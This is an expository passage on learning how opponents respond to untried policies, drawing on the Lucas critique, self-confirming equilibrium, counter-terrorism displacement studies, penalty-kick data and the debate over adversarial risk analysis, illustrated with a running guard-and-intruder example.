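The high tax had only been tried as part of a rule that also promised low taxes in peacetime. The adviser might reasonably have thought it had already been tested fairly, because the accounts contained many high-tax years. In the notation above, *x* is the year's tax and *a* is planting. The probability of planting, given a high tax that year, is 1 under the old rule and 0 under the new one.

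Lucas worked through several real policies, including tax credits for firms that buy equipment. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of tax incentives by assuming that firms would regard every change as permanent. A government fighting a recession wants firms to see the credit as temporary, so that they buy now instead of later. Lucas calculated that if firms knew a credit would be unavailable for five years on average and then available for one, it could have about 4.5 times the effect it would have if they thought it was permanent. He made some simplifying assumptions, including that firms adjust fully within a year, and expected a more realistic version to give a smaller figure.

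His best-known example was the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In his model, sellers produce more when prices rise unexpectedly, because each seller partly mistakes the general rise for a rise in the price of their own product. Data from a period of fairly stable policy would therefore show higher output when inflation was higher. A government that relied on this pattern and raised inflation permanently would get no lasting increase in output, because sellers would come to expect the higher inflation.

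Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods, and he expected them to improve. They did well partly because forecasters kept adjusting the equations to fit recent errors. Lucas argued that this success was no evidence that the models could compare policies. Similarly, the guard's model predicted the intruder correctly on all 200 nights, but that is no evidence of its accuracy after a move to South.

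How much behaviour changes when a policy changes is still an empirical question. Keynesian economists doubted that the Lucas critique explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s. If people react slowly or only a little, a model estimated under the old policy may be good enough for a while. But the planner would need to know that the reaction is slow or small, and records from a single policy can't show that.

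### Beliefs that play never tests

The intruder's response to a guard at South is an example of *off-path behaviour*, which is what a player would do in situations that the current plans never bring about. *Self-confirming equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes how mistakes about off-path behaviour can last indefinitely. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player's plan is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens. Unlike in an ordinary equilibrium, the beliefs may be wrong about what would have happened otherwise.

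Suppose the intruder can use only South because of his boat, but the guard believes that he would switch to North if South were guarded. The guard compares a loss of 1 a night from staying at North with an expected loss of 3 from moving to South, and stays. The intruder keeps using South, as the guard expects. Moving to South would stop every break-in, but nothing the guard sees while at North can show that the belief is wrong.

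When there are two players and both have correct beliefs about chance events, whatever happens in a self-confirming equilibrium of this kind also happens in some ordinary equilibrium. For example, an ordinary equilibrium in which the intruder would respond to a guard at South by trying North produces the same 200 nights. But an intruder who can't reach North would have no reason to respond that way, so a mistaken belief explains the guard's behaviour better.

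Fudenberg and Levine's 2009 paper compares this mistake with the dictator's. The dictator wrongly believed that a bad policy was good, so she tried it and found out, whereas a planner who wrongly believes that a good policy is bad never tries it and gets no new data. Fudenberg and Levine simulated a choice between a familiar policy and an untried one. In one pair of cases, the policy maker valued a result in the next period at 90% of the same result now. When the untried policy really gained 0.5 a period but the policy maker expected it to lose 0.5, the policy maker never adopted it. When it really lost 0.5 but the policy maker expected it to gain 0.5, the policy maker adopted it, gradually learned that it was worse and went back to the familiar policy, spending a little under half the time on the right policy (with earlier periods counting for more).

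Laboratory experiments suggest that this kind of ignorance can lose people money. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the other rejects it, both get nothing. Proposers usually offer close to half and never learn whether the other person would have accepted less. Fudenberg and Levine distinguish losses that players take knowingly, such as rejecting a low offer, from losses they could discover only by acting differently. The proposers' undiscovered losses were three to five times as large as the losses responders took knowingly. Participants typically played only about ten rounds, so they had little reason to use several of them to test lower offers.

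### Deterrence and the missing events

If a defence works by discouraging attacks, its success leaves a planner with fewer attacks to count. The guard's log shows no attempts on North in 200 nights. It would look the same whether nobody was interested in North or the intruder wanted to get in there above all and only the guard's presence stopped him. A manager reviewing the budget therefore could not conclude from the log that guarding North is a waste.

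Sandler's *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (2003) reports figures that raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. The US State Department counted 480 attacks by international terrorists on American interests between 1998 and 2000, only one of them on American soil. Counting only attacks at home would have suggested almost no threat, but the worldwide total rose from 111 to 200 a year, and in 2001 attacks within the United States killed almost 3,000 people. Sandler thinks American defences deflected attacks abroad, and notes that terrorists often strike less-watched targets when the authorities concentrate on a likely one. The counts fit that explanation, but they would also fit if American targets abroad had always been easier to reach.

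A planner can learn from attacks that a defence failed to deter, but when a defence seems to be working perfectly, there are no attacks to study. The planner therefore cannot estimate how much of the peace is due to the defence, or how much of it would last if the defence were cut.

### Inferring aims from past choices

One reply to the missing-data argument is that the planner doesn't need a record of the response, because the opponent's aims may stay the same when the plan changes. If past choices show what the opponent wants, the planner can work out what would serve those aims under the new plan. Economists call this kind of inference *revealed preference*. The dictator could have avoided her mistake this way. Under a permanent high tax, seed corn is worth 1 to the peasant if he eats it and 0 if he plants it, so anyone who knew these payoffs would have expected him to eat it.

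Lucas similarly thought economists could predict the response to a new policy if they understood how people form expectations and if the government announced the policy clearly enough for people to understand it. In *Payoff information and self-confirming equilibrium* (1999), Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine built the same idea into the theory by assuming that players use what they know about each other's payoffs to form beliefs about off-path behaviour. This rules out some of the mistaken beliefs that could otherwise last.

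But the guard also has to identify the opponent's aims. Let *v*ₙ and *v*ₛ be what the intruder gains by getting in through North and South. If the guard covers North with probability *g*, an attempt on North is worth (1 − *g*)*v*ₙ on average and an attempt on South is worth *g**v*ₛ. When the guard is always at North, *g* is 1, so an attempt on North is worth 0 and an attempt on South is worth *v*ₛ. The intruder then prefers South as long as *v*ₛ is more than 0, whatever *v*ₙ is. The records of the 200 nights therefore put no limit on how much he wants to get in through North, which the guard needs to know before leaving it.

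If the guard had varied the odds in the past, the intruder's choices would reveal more. Suppose the guard once covered North on 60% of nights, chosen at random, and an intruder who knew those odds tried North. Then 0.4*v*ₙ must be at least 0.6*v*ₛ, so he values North at least 1.5 times as much as South. If he switched to South when the guard raised North's coverage to 80%, he values North at most four times as much. The true ratio in the example is 3. The guard could now predict that the intruder would go to North if the guard stood at South every night, even though the guard had never tried that plan. In this example, inferring the intruder's aims helps the guard make this prediction, but the inference depends on a varied record.

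The calculation also assumes that the intruder knows the odds and chooses his best response to them. Not everyone reasons that far ahead, so knowing an opponent's aims isn't enough to predict what the opponent will do. Fudenberg and Levine point out that knowing the payoffs is enough to predict a rational response when one side moves and the other responds once. In a longer exchange, however, a surprising move may be a sign that the planner was wrong about the other side's payoffs from the start. An opponent who expects the planner to infer aims from choices can also make misleading choices on purpose.

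The reply is strongest when the planner has good reason, independent of the record, to believe that the opponent wants a particular thing. It is usually safe to assume that a company wants profit or that a poker player wants chips. But the members of a secretive group may not agree on what they want. An analyst studying such a group may end up choosing the aims that best explain its past attacks, and several quite different sets of aims may explain them equally well.

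### Past changes of plan as experiments

A planner who has changed plans before can compare the opponent's behaviour before and after each change. The record then shows the opponent's responses to several plans instead of one. If a proposed plan resembles one the planner has already tried, the lack of a record for the new plan matters less.

Metal detectors at airports are the most studied example in counter-terrorism. A 1978 study by William Landes found far fewer hijackings in the three years after American airports introduced them in 1973. *Testing a rational choice model*, a later statistical study of hijackings, also found that new attempts became less likely when metal detectors and police at passenger checkpoints made arrest more certain. An airport manager could reasonably call the policy a success on this evidence.

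In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Enders and Sandler studied whether terrorists switched to other types of attack after a new policy began. They used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, divided by type. They built a statistical model that predicted the count of each type from the recent counts of all types, and tested whether the counts shifted when each of six policies began. They found that after metal detectors were introduced, hijackings and attacks on diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and incidents in which attackers barricaded themselves in with hostages rose.

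The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports Enders's finding that other complex attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings one for one. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that summarises research on crime programmes, gives a combined estimate from a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, in which tighter airport security was associated with about 6.8 more non-hijacking attacks per unit of time. When the review counted hijackings and other attacks together, security had no statistically significant effect. That doesn't prove the total stayed the same, because noisy data can hide a real change. The same number of attacks may also do more or less harm.

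*A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) points to a long tradition of research on crime prevention in which whether a measure displaces crime often depends on the particular features of the crime. Sometimes the benefits spread instead, and crime also falls at places or among groups that the measure did not target. The hijacking figures from before 1973 could not have shown which of these would happen.

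The study of metal detectors overcomes the missing-data problem for that measure about as well as historical data can, but it is less helpful for predicting the response to the next one. If diplomats were better protected, kidnappers might go back to hijacking aircraft, choose businessmen instead, or give up. The attackers may also have changed. Sandler describes a shift from left-wing towards religious motives, and cites an estimate that each attack after the Cold War was 17 percentage points more likely to cause death or injury. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review, also reported an almost complete absence of high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures.

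Small changes of plan can give the wrong idea about large ones. Fudenberg and Levine imagine two countries that compete for a multinational company's investment. Each normally grants the company a monopoly, but occasionally one of them refuses. The company then takes its money to the other country, and the one that refused gets nothing. Analysts for an international agency compare the cases and find that total welfare, counting both the country and the company, is 0 in a country without a monopoly and averages 3.3 in a country with one. So the agency keeps monopolies. But if neither country granted one, the company would have nowhere better to go and would still invest, and each country's welfare would be 4. The past refusals were real experiments and the analysts measured their results correctly, but in each one only one country changed its policy.

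Similarly, in the two-gate example, moving the guard to South for one night in 50 might not change an intruder's habits. If he kept using South, the guard would learn that the intruder ignores an occasional change, but a permanent move could still send him to North.

### Pooling similar opponents

If this intruder has never faced a guard at South, the guard's own log cannot show how he would respond, but records of other intruders may. Suppose guards at 40 similar sites moved from North to South, and the intruders at 30 of those sites switched gates. If this intruder is like the others, there is a 75% chance that he will switch too. Moving then has an expected loss of 2.25 a night, compared with 1 for staying, so the guard should stay at North.

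It depends on what "similar" means. If the 40 guards moved because they saw signs that their intruders weren't paying attention, intruders in general would switch more often than 75% of the time. Brown and Cox's figures also show how pooling strong attackers with weak ones can reverse the ranking of two attacks.

Poker programs have far more data on this problem than a guard has. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) describes a method that starts from beliefs about players in general, which may come from a database of past play, and updates them as the opponent acts. In a simple version, the program stores its starting beliefs as counts. If these are 6 big bets and 4 small ones, the program expects a big bet 60% of the time. After the opponent makes 10 big bets in a row, the estimate rises to 16 out of 20, or 80%.

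The calculation assumes that the opponent follows a fixed plan. Ganzfried and Sun prove that slightly wrong estimates of the opponent's odds lead only to slightly wrong estimates of the payoff. But they list ways an estimate can go badly wrong. The opponent may be improving, or adapting to the program, or may have played cautiously at first so as to turn aggressive once the program expected caution.

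Poker also hides part of what the opponent actually did. In Ganzfried and Sun's small example, the opponent holds a king or a jack with equal probability, and the other player always holds a queen. The opponent can bet $10 or $1. If half of the opponent's bets are big, the opponent might be betting big with every king and never with a jack, or the reverse. Folding to a big bet costs the player with the queen $1, while calling loses $11 against a king and wins $11 against a jack. A player who always folds to big bets never sees which card the opponent held, so a thousand more hands played this way would not show which explanation is right. Records from other tables could help if somebody there called a big bet.

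### Penalty kicks

Penalty kicks in football are close to ideal for learning from records. Professionals take many of them, cameras record every one, and the kicker clearly wants to score while the goalkeeper wants to stop him. The kick is so fast that the goalkeeper has to choose a side at about the same time as the kicker, as in the two-gate game.

Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, analysed 1,417 kicks. Kickers have a stronger side, and the share of kicks that produced a goal depended on both players' choices:

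| | Goalkeeper goes to kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper goes to kicker's stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kick to weaker side** | 58% | 95% |
| **Kick to stronger side** | 93% | 70% |

The same arithmetic as for Holmes and Moriarty gives an equilibrium in which kickers choose their weaker side 39% of the time and goalkeepers go to that side 42% of the time. The actual figures were 40% and 42%. Individual players also scored or saved about equally often whichever side they chose, and their choices showed no pattern from kick to kick that an opponent could use.

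Because both sides vary their choices, every cell of the table contains many kicks, and analysts can estimate the payoffs well, which the guard with 200 nights at North could not do. But nearly all the kicks come from matches in which goalkeepers go to the weaker side about 42% of the time, so they don't directly show what kickers would do against a goalkeeper who went there 70% of the time. The payoffs imply that kickers should then aim at their stronger side, and most of them probably would eventually, since they so clearly want to score. The payoff table doesn't show how many kicks it would take them to notice the change.

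Goalkeepers hardly ever stay in the middle for a penalty, so past kicks provide the least data on that plan. *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous* (Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose, 2002) covers 459 penalties in the French and Italian leagues. Kickers aimed at the middle 79 times, but goalkeepers stayed there only 11 times, and both happened on just 3 kicks. A coach who wanted a goalkeeper to stay in the middle for one kick in five would have only those 3 kicks to estimate his save rate on shots aimed there, and no record of where kickers would aim once they had heard about the plan.

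## Whether an opponent's choice can be given a probability

After 200 nights at North, the guard can't tell whether the intruder follows a fixed habit or watches the guard, but must still choose where to stand tomorrow. Let *h* be the probability that the intruder follows a fixed habit. The average loss per night is then 3(1 − *h*) if the guard moves to South and 1 if the guard stays, so moving is better only if *h* is more than 2/3.

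A guard who puts *h* at 0.6 expects to lose 1.2 a night by moving, and so stays, while one who puts it at 0.7 expects to lose 0.9, and so moves. The two may agree about every payoff and have read the same log, since reading it doesn't change either one's *prior*, the belief about *h* held beforehand. Allowing for uncertainty about *h* doesn't help either, because the expected loss depends only on the average value of *h*. A guard who thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely should act as if *h* were 0.5, and stay.

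Game theorists and risk analysts have argued since at least the 1980s about whether numbers like this are worth having.

### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

On the subjective view, a probability measures how strongly someone believes something, so it can apply to a single event with no record of similar cases. Kadane and Larkey (1982) applied this view to game theory in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. They held that a player needs only a probability for each of the opponent's possible actions, and can then pick the action with the best average payoff without finding an equilibrium. They also complained that game theorists since von Neumann and Morgenstern had mostly searched for "solution concepts", rules such as equilibrium that pick out the right way to play, and had often failed to distinguish how people should play from how they do play.

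Suppose the guard and the intruder choose their gates at the same time, and the guard believes the intruder will try North with probability *r*. The guard loses 1 − *r* on average by covering North and 3*r* by covering South, so the guard should cover North if *r* is more than 1/4 and South if it is less. A guard who takes *r* to be 0.2, the rate in the earlier log of 100 nights, covers South.

John Harsanyi replied in the same issue of *Management Science* with *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Harsanyi, 1982). He argued that solution concepts describe how to act rationally when all the players expect each other to act rationally, so a player who rejects them ignores important information. In the two-gate game, an intruder who can follow the guard's reasoning will make a belief of 0.2 badly wrong by trying North for certain. Only the equilibrium value of 1/4 can still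 be correct when the intruder reasons this way. Harsanyi added that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect complete rationality from each other.

Penalty kicks support Harsanyi, because kickers chose each side almost exactly as often as the equilibrium predicts. Someone who knew the payoffs could therefore have given each side a very accurate probability without seeing any past choices. The guessing game in *Politiken* supports Kadane and Larkey, because a rough idea of how newspaper readers think was more useful than the equilibrium. The stag hunt is also a problem for Harsanyi's argument, because a hunter who knows that the other is rational still needs to judge how likely the other is to expect each equilibrium.

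A subjectivist can answer that nothing stops a player from using knowledge of the opponent's rationality when forming a probability. This seems right, but nearly all the difficulty is in forming the probability, and the advice to have one doesn't help with that. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua say that the difficulty of assessing these probabilities is the key objection to Kadane and Larkey's approach.

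Harsanyi's position also has a difficulty when players don't know each other's aims. For these games, he gives each player a *type*, representing what that player privately knows, and assumes that everyone starts with the same probabilities for the types and knows that the others do too. Rios and Rios Insua consider this unrealistic for counter-terrorism, where both sides try to hide what they know.

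If the intruder can see the guard before choosing, the guard also needs a separate set of probabilities for the intruder's actions under each of the guard's plans. The intruder tries South with probability 1 if the guard is at North, and with probability *h* if the guard is at South.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The dispute had larger stakes when the United States began to assess the risk of terrorism after 2001. Engineers had developed probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA, to study accidents at nuclear reactors. Analysts who adapted it to terrorism often used this formula:

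Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the loss from a successful attack. If an attack has a 1% chance of happening this year, would succeed half the time and would then kill 2,000 people, the risk is 10 expected deaths a year.

*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) describes how government came to use probabilistic risk analysis (PRA). A 2004 presidential directive required regular assessments of the threat from biological weapons, with the first due by January 2006. The Department of Homeland Security considered three methods and chose one based mainly on PRA. Its analysts could use event trees, diagrams that start with a choice of weapon and target and branch at each later step, with a probability on every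 branch.

The department then asked the National Research Council to review the work. In 2008 the council's committee recommended that the department use models in which terrorists observe American defences and pursue their own objectives. These models would calculate attack probabilities from the terrorist's decision instead of relying on an expert's estimate. Gerald Brown, Louis Anthony Cox, Gregory Parnell and David Banks, whose later papers continued the argument, helped write the report.

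Policy makers already act on intelligence about what opponents might do, and Ezell and colleagues defended estimated probabilities by arguing that numbers express this intelligence more clearly than words. In 1951, for example, American intelligence officers wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officers responsible, had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but readers at the State Department took the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent's colleagues had all agreed to the sentence, but when he asked what odds they had meant, their answers ran from 80 to 20 in favour to 80 to 20 against.

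They accepted that absolute probabilities are very hard to get from experts, but thought comparisons were easier. An analyst who can't give the probability of a nuclear attack in the next ten years may still be able to judge that a bomb spreading medical radioactive material is more likely than an improvised nuclear device, because the bomb is easier to build.

Ezell and colleagues also answered the objection that terrorists adapt. An analyst can assess the probabilities given current defences, and reassess them when somebody proposes a new defence. For example, an earlier analysis judged that protecting airliners against shoulder-fired missiles would strongly deter terrorists from using such missiles. All probabilities are conditional on what the analyst knows, and Ezell and colleagues saw "no fundamental difference" in this respect between terrorism and natural or engineered systems. They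 warned that analysts can rarely find out whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, so they recommended showing decision makers the reassessed risks alongside the original ones.

Formally, this is a good answer. A subjective probability can be conditional on anything, including a plan that nobody has tried, and the two-gate guard does need to reassess for each defence. But the guard's reassessment for South is the number *h*, which the procedure does not supply.

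### A ranking that an attacker can read

Brown and Cox disputed the claim that there is no fundamental difference. In their simplest example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they may be too unlikely to succeed, so he carries out the middle one. The two attacks ranked most likely then have a probability of 0 whatever order the experts chose, so better experts would not help.

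A different attacker, unsure what will work, might try whatever the defender's analysts rank as most likely to succeed. The predicted attack then happens even if the analysts ranked the options at random. A reviewer who checked only whether it happened would judge their prediction fully accurate.

Both attackers know the analysts' results, which a government can try to keep secret. Brown and Cox have another objection that holds even if the results stay secret. The formula contains the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and this probability depends on how choosy the attacker is. Suppose the chance of success varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. An attacker who goes ahead on the first day that the chance is at least 50% waits 2 days on average and succeeds 75% of the time. Against an equally well-defended target, one who holds out for 90%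 waits 10 days and succeeds 95% of the time.

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that, under fairly mild conditions, at least one forecast would come true if published, even though people react to it. The forecast must be a number in a fixed range, and the reaction must be continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast changes the outcome only slightly.

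The traffic forecast illustrates the proof. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between the ring road and the back streets, and let *f*(*x*) be the number who take the ring road if the radio station predicts *x*. A prediction of 0 can't be too high and a prediction of 1,000 can't be too low, so *f*(*x*) − *x* is at least 0 when *x* is 0 and at most 0 when *x* is 1,000. If *f* is continuous, the difference must be 0 for some *x* in that range, and a forecast of that *x* comes true. For instance, if *f*(*x*) = 900 − 0.8*x*, a forecast of 700 cars brings only 340, but a forecast of 500 brings 500.

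The station has to know the drivers' response function, *f*, to find the right forecast. It could not learn *f* from traffic counts taken before it began to broadcast, even if they covered many years.

The result also fails if the reaction jumps, as it often does when an attacker picks one target. Suppose the guard publishes a forecast that the intruder will try North with probability *r*, and then stands at whichever gate is better given that forecast. If *r* is above 1/4, the guard stands at North, and an intruder who has read the forecast always tries South. If *r* is below 1/4, the guard stands at South, and the intruder always tries North. All of these forecasts are wrong, but a forecast of 1/4, the intruder's equilibrium rate, could come true, because the guard can then randomize at the equilibrium odds and give the intruder no reason to prefer either gate.

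For Brown and Cox's five attacks, the experts' forecast would similarly be correct if they rated all five equally likely and the attacker responded by picking one at random. But the forecast wouldn't tell the defender which attack to prepare for.

### An attacker who can do research

In Brown and Cox's second main example, the analysis is secret. An attacker can carry out plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Both sides know these figures. Without defences, a successful attack would kill 1 million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or split the budget, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed, and the defences don't change his chance of success, so he ignores them.

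If the attacker has to act on what he knows now, he chooses B. The defender should then guard B, because that saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. He has a 60% chance of learning that it will, in which case he uses it and succeeds. He has a 40% chance of learning that it won't, in which case he falls back on A, which works 30% of the time. Guarding B still saves 540,000. But splitting the budget now saves 480,000 when he uses B plus 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 96,000 when he uses A, for a total of 576,000. The defender should split the budget, even though B was the attacker's better option given what the two sides knew at the start.

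If he can research both plans, he attacks only when at least one will work. Brown and Cox assume that he picks A if both will. The results are as follows:

| | No research | Research on B only | Research on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker tries A** | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| **Attacker tries B** | 100% | 60% | 42% |
| **Some attack succeeds** | 60% | 72% | 72% |
| **Lives saved by guarding B** | 540,000 | 540,000 | 378,000 |
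| **Lives saved by splitting** | 480,000 | 576,000 | 576,000 |

The probability of an attempt at A can therefore be 0, 0.3 or 0.4, although Brown and Cox's summary lists 0.3, 0.4 and 1. In this example, letting the attacker research both plans raises the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72%, although Brown and Cox write that the defender's risk is lowest in that case because the attacker sometimes gives up. He does give up 28% of the time, but only when the attack would have failed anyway.

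Research matters only if it could change the attacker's choice. Suppose he could learn from it that B's chance is 80% or 40%, and that A's is 35% or 25%. B is better in every case, so he chooses B with or without the research, and the defender should guard B.

A supporter of the formula could reply that it gives the right answer here if the analyst knows that the attacker can research B. The threat from B is then 60% and its vulnerability is 100%, because the attacker attempts B only when he knows it will work. The threat from A is 40% and its vulnerability is 30%. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker may learn, and recommend that they do so. They object to analysts who skip this step and estimate the probability of attack directly from their own information.

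Brown and Cox also think the analyst often won't know what the attacker can research. The defender could assign a probability, *s*, to research on B only. Guarding B saves 540,000 whatever *s* is, while splitting saves 480,000 + 96,000*s*, so splitting is better if *s* is more than 62.5%. The defender's decision then depends on one number about what kind of opponent this is, as the guard's did with *h*. Brown and Cox prefer to hedge by choosing a defence that does tolerably well under every probability the defender can't rule out.

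### The reply and the rejoinder

In a letter to the journal, Barry Ezell and Andrew Collins answered that it is an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know when they assess the probability of an attack. Brown and Cox (2011), who quote the letter in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. In their earlier figures on strong and weak attackers, for instance, the defender's records pointed to the wrong attack because only the attackers knew who was well trained.

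Ezell and Collins also objected that toy examples don't prove the alternative methods would work on a real assessment. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the logic, and their examples refute the claim that conditioning works the same way for terrorists as for earthquakes. But a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula leads real analysts to protect the wrong things, or that another method would do better with the same poor information. The examples also don't refute a more modest claim by Ezell and colleagues, that every approach has limitations and no single one is enough.

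The two sides also disagreed about the record of experts. Brown and Cox had cited Philip Tetlock's research as showing that expert probabilities for political events and conflicts are slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell and Collins pointed to a military early-warning system for international crises that aimed for 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of that system by Sean O'Brien, who found that naive models could come close to the target by relying largely on a country's recent past. Such models miss every outbreak and end of a conflict, which are the changes that matter. If a country has one war in ten years, a model that always predicts that next month will be like this month is wrong in only 2 months out of 120.

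Forecasters do get scored on questions about opponents. Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues report in *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling* that nearly 30% of one set of questions put to experts somehow involved adversaries, such as whether Syria would use chemical or biological weapons before January 2013. Good scores on such questions would count against the view that expert judgement is worthless, but they would only measure how well experts predict opponents under the policies actually in force. A defender choosing between policies also needs predictions for the policies that nobody adopts, which are never scored.

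### Adversarial risk analysis

Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, proposed a method that borrows from both sides of the dispute. Like Kadane and Larkey, they advise one player and give that player a probability for each of the opponent's actions. But they get the probabilities by analysing the opponent's decision, which uses some of the information that Harsanyi said the subjective approach throws away. For a defender facing an attacker, the method works like this:

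1. The defender lists both sides' options and judges how good each result would be for her. She still lacks the probability of each attack under each defence.
2. She sets out the decision as the attacker would see it, including what he wants, how likely he thinks each attack is to succeed and, if he can't see her defence, which defence he expects.
3. She doesn't know these things, so she gives each one a range of possible values and a probability distribution over the range.
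4. A computer draws a value for each, works out the attacker's best choice for those values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The share of draws in which he chooses an attack is her probability for that attack.
5. She chooses the defence with the best average result for her, using those probabilities.

In symbols, let Ψ(*d*, *a*) be the average payoff that the attacker expects from attack *a* when the defence is *d*. It varies from draw to draw because the defender is unsure of his aims and beliefs. Her probability for the attack is then

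P(*a* | *d*) = P(Ψ(*d*, *a*) is the largest of the attacker's options).

Ríos Insua and colleagues give an example in which the attacker sees the defence and then decides whether to attack. A failed attack is worth 0 to him, a successful one is worth 1, and not attacking is worth *u*, which is somewhere in between. He attacks if his chance of success is greater than *u*. The defender thinks *u* is probably low, with an average of 1/3. She thinks he would put his chance of success between 50% and 100% without the defence and between 10% and 40% with it, and she treats every value in each range as equally likely. Simulating his decision from these estimates gives a 92% probability of attack without the defence and 43% with it.

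The defence therefore seems to deter about half the attacks, but this depends on the defender's judgement of *u*. If she had thought every value of *u* from 0 to 1 equally likely, the same calculation would have given a 75% chance of attack without the defence and 25% with it.

### Where to stop the regress

If the attacker can't see the defence, the defender faces the same regress as Holmes and Moriarty. Rios and Rios Insua have the defender keep reasoning for as long as she has information about the next layer, rather than end the regress with an equilibrium. She fills in the last layer with a direct judgement or, if she knows nothing, a distribution that treats all possibilities alike. She should then vary that last distribution and see whether her decision changes. If it does, she needs more information.

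In their example, a defender must decide whether to put undercover marshals on all flights over the United States. The figures are invented. She thinks she has an 80% chance of facing a sophisticated attacker who can analyse her decision, and a 20% chance of facing one whose reasoning she knows little about. For the sophisticated attacker, she works out what he would expect her to do, given what he thinks she believes about the chance of a hijacking. She has no information about what he thinks she believes, so she allows any value from 0 to 100%. For the other attacker, she models one less level of reasoning and directly judges that he puts the chance of marshals at around 75%.

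In the simulation, the sophisticated attacker attempts a hijacking with probability 0.84 and the other attacker with probability 0.39. Weighting these by 80% and 20% gives an overall probability of 0.75. On a scale where the defender's best result is worth 100, using marshals averages 74.0 and not using them averages 45.9.

The decision about marshals doesn't require a precise probability of an attempt, though a defender might reasonably distrust an estimate built on so many guesses. If *q* is that probability, marshals are worth 80 − 8*q* and having none is worth 100 − 72*q*, so marshals are better whenever *q* is more than about 31%. The estimate of 75% could be somewhat more than twice the true probability without changing the decision. The guard's decision is more sensitive to error, because a reasonable guess for *h* could easily fall on either side of the 2/3 threshold.

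A second example by Rios and Rios Insua shows what a defender can gain or lose by acting on a guess about the opponent's beliefs. She has half her resources at each of two sites, and the chance that an attack on a site fails equals the share of resources there. The attacker doesn't know how she has divided them, but she thinks he overestimates the share at Site 1. She can move some resources, but he will see the move and draw conclusions from it. In their simulation, her best option is to move 15% of the total from Site 1 to Site 2, leaving 35% and 65%. The attacker should then choose Site 2 with probability 94%. If she moved much more, he would realise that Site 1 was now weaker.

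With that move, an attack fails about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if she leaves the resources evenly divided. But the even split gives her 50% whatever the attacker believes. If she makes the move but has misjudged him and he attacks Site 1, the attack fails only 35% of the time.

### What still comes from judgement

In adversarial risk analysis, people supply nearly all the inputs to the computer's calculations. In the marshals example, the defender judges what each attacker wants, how likely the attacker thinks he is to succeed, how likely each kind of attacker is, and where to stop the regress. Analysts may get the attacker's aims by interviewing specialists, who answer on his behalf and may never have met him. In one method that Ríos Insua and colleagues describe, experts rank the attacker's options as they think he would, and a program finds the aims that best fit their rankings.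 This method again relies on expert rankings, but the experts rank what the attacker would prefer instead of how likely he is to do it.

The analysis usually assumes that the attacker picks the option he thinks is best. Some analysts relax this assumption by making the probability of each attack proportional to his expected gain from it, so that attacks worth 60 and 40 to him would get probabilities of 60% and 40%. Rios and Rios Insua object that an attacker trying to do as well as possible would always choose the attack worth 60. They defend the assumption of a rational attacker by citing research in which terrorists tend to use their limited resources where they can do a lot of damage with a high chance of success.

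The method can also allow for other kinds of opponent. *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Banks and Rios, 2016) includes opponents who choose at random and opponents who choose more deliberately. The defender then has to say how likely each kind is. For the guard, that number is *h*. Distributions over what the intruder gains at each gate would add nothing, because an intruder who watches the guard and sees South covered will go to North as long as he gains anything there. The guard would still have to decide whether *h* is more than 2/3.

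Breaking a hard judgement into easier ones may still make it better. An analyst who has to write down what the attacker wants and knows is less likely to forget that the attacker can do research or observe the defences. Supporters have offered some evidence of this benefit, but it is weak. Ríos Insua and colleagues used a simulation to compare their method with asking experts directly for the probability of attack. They assumed that the experts could give any pair of probabilities, one with the defence and one without, as long as the defence did not make an attack more likely. The variance of these answers, a measure of how widely they scatter, was about 0.056, compared with about 0.000022 for the estimates from their own method. They concluded that their method tends to be more precise.

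The second figure appears to be only simulation noise. In their set-up the true probability for the undefended case is 2/3, and each estimate used 10,000 random draws. The variance of such an estimate is (2/3 × 1/3) ÷ 10,000, which is 0.000022. More draws could make it arbitrarily small without adding any information about the attacker. Every simulation also used the same assumptions about the attacker, but real analysts would disagree about them. Ríos Insua and colleagues planned experiments with people to test whether the method helps.

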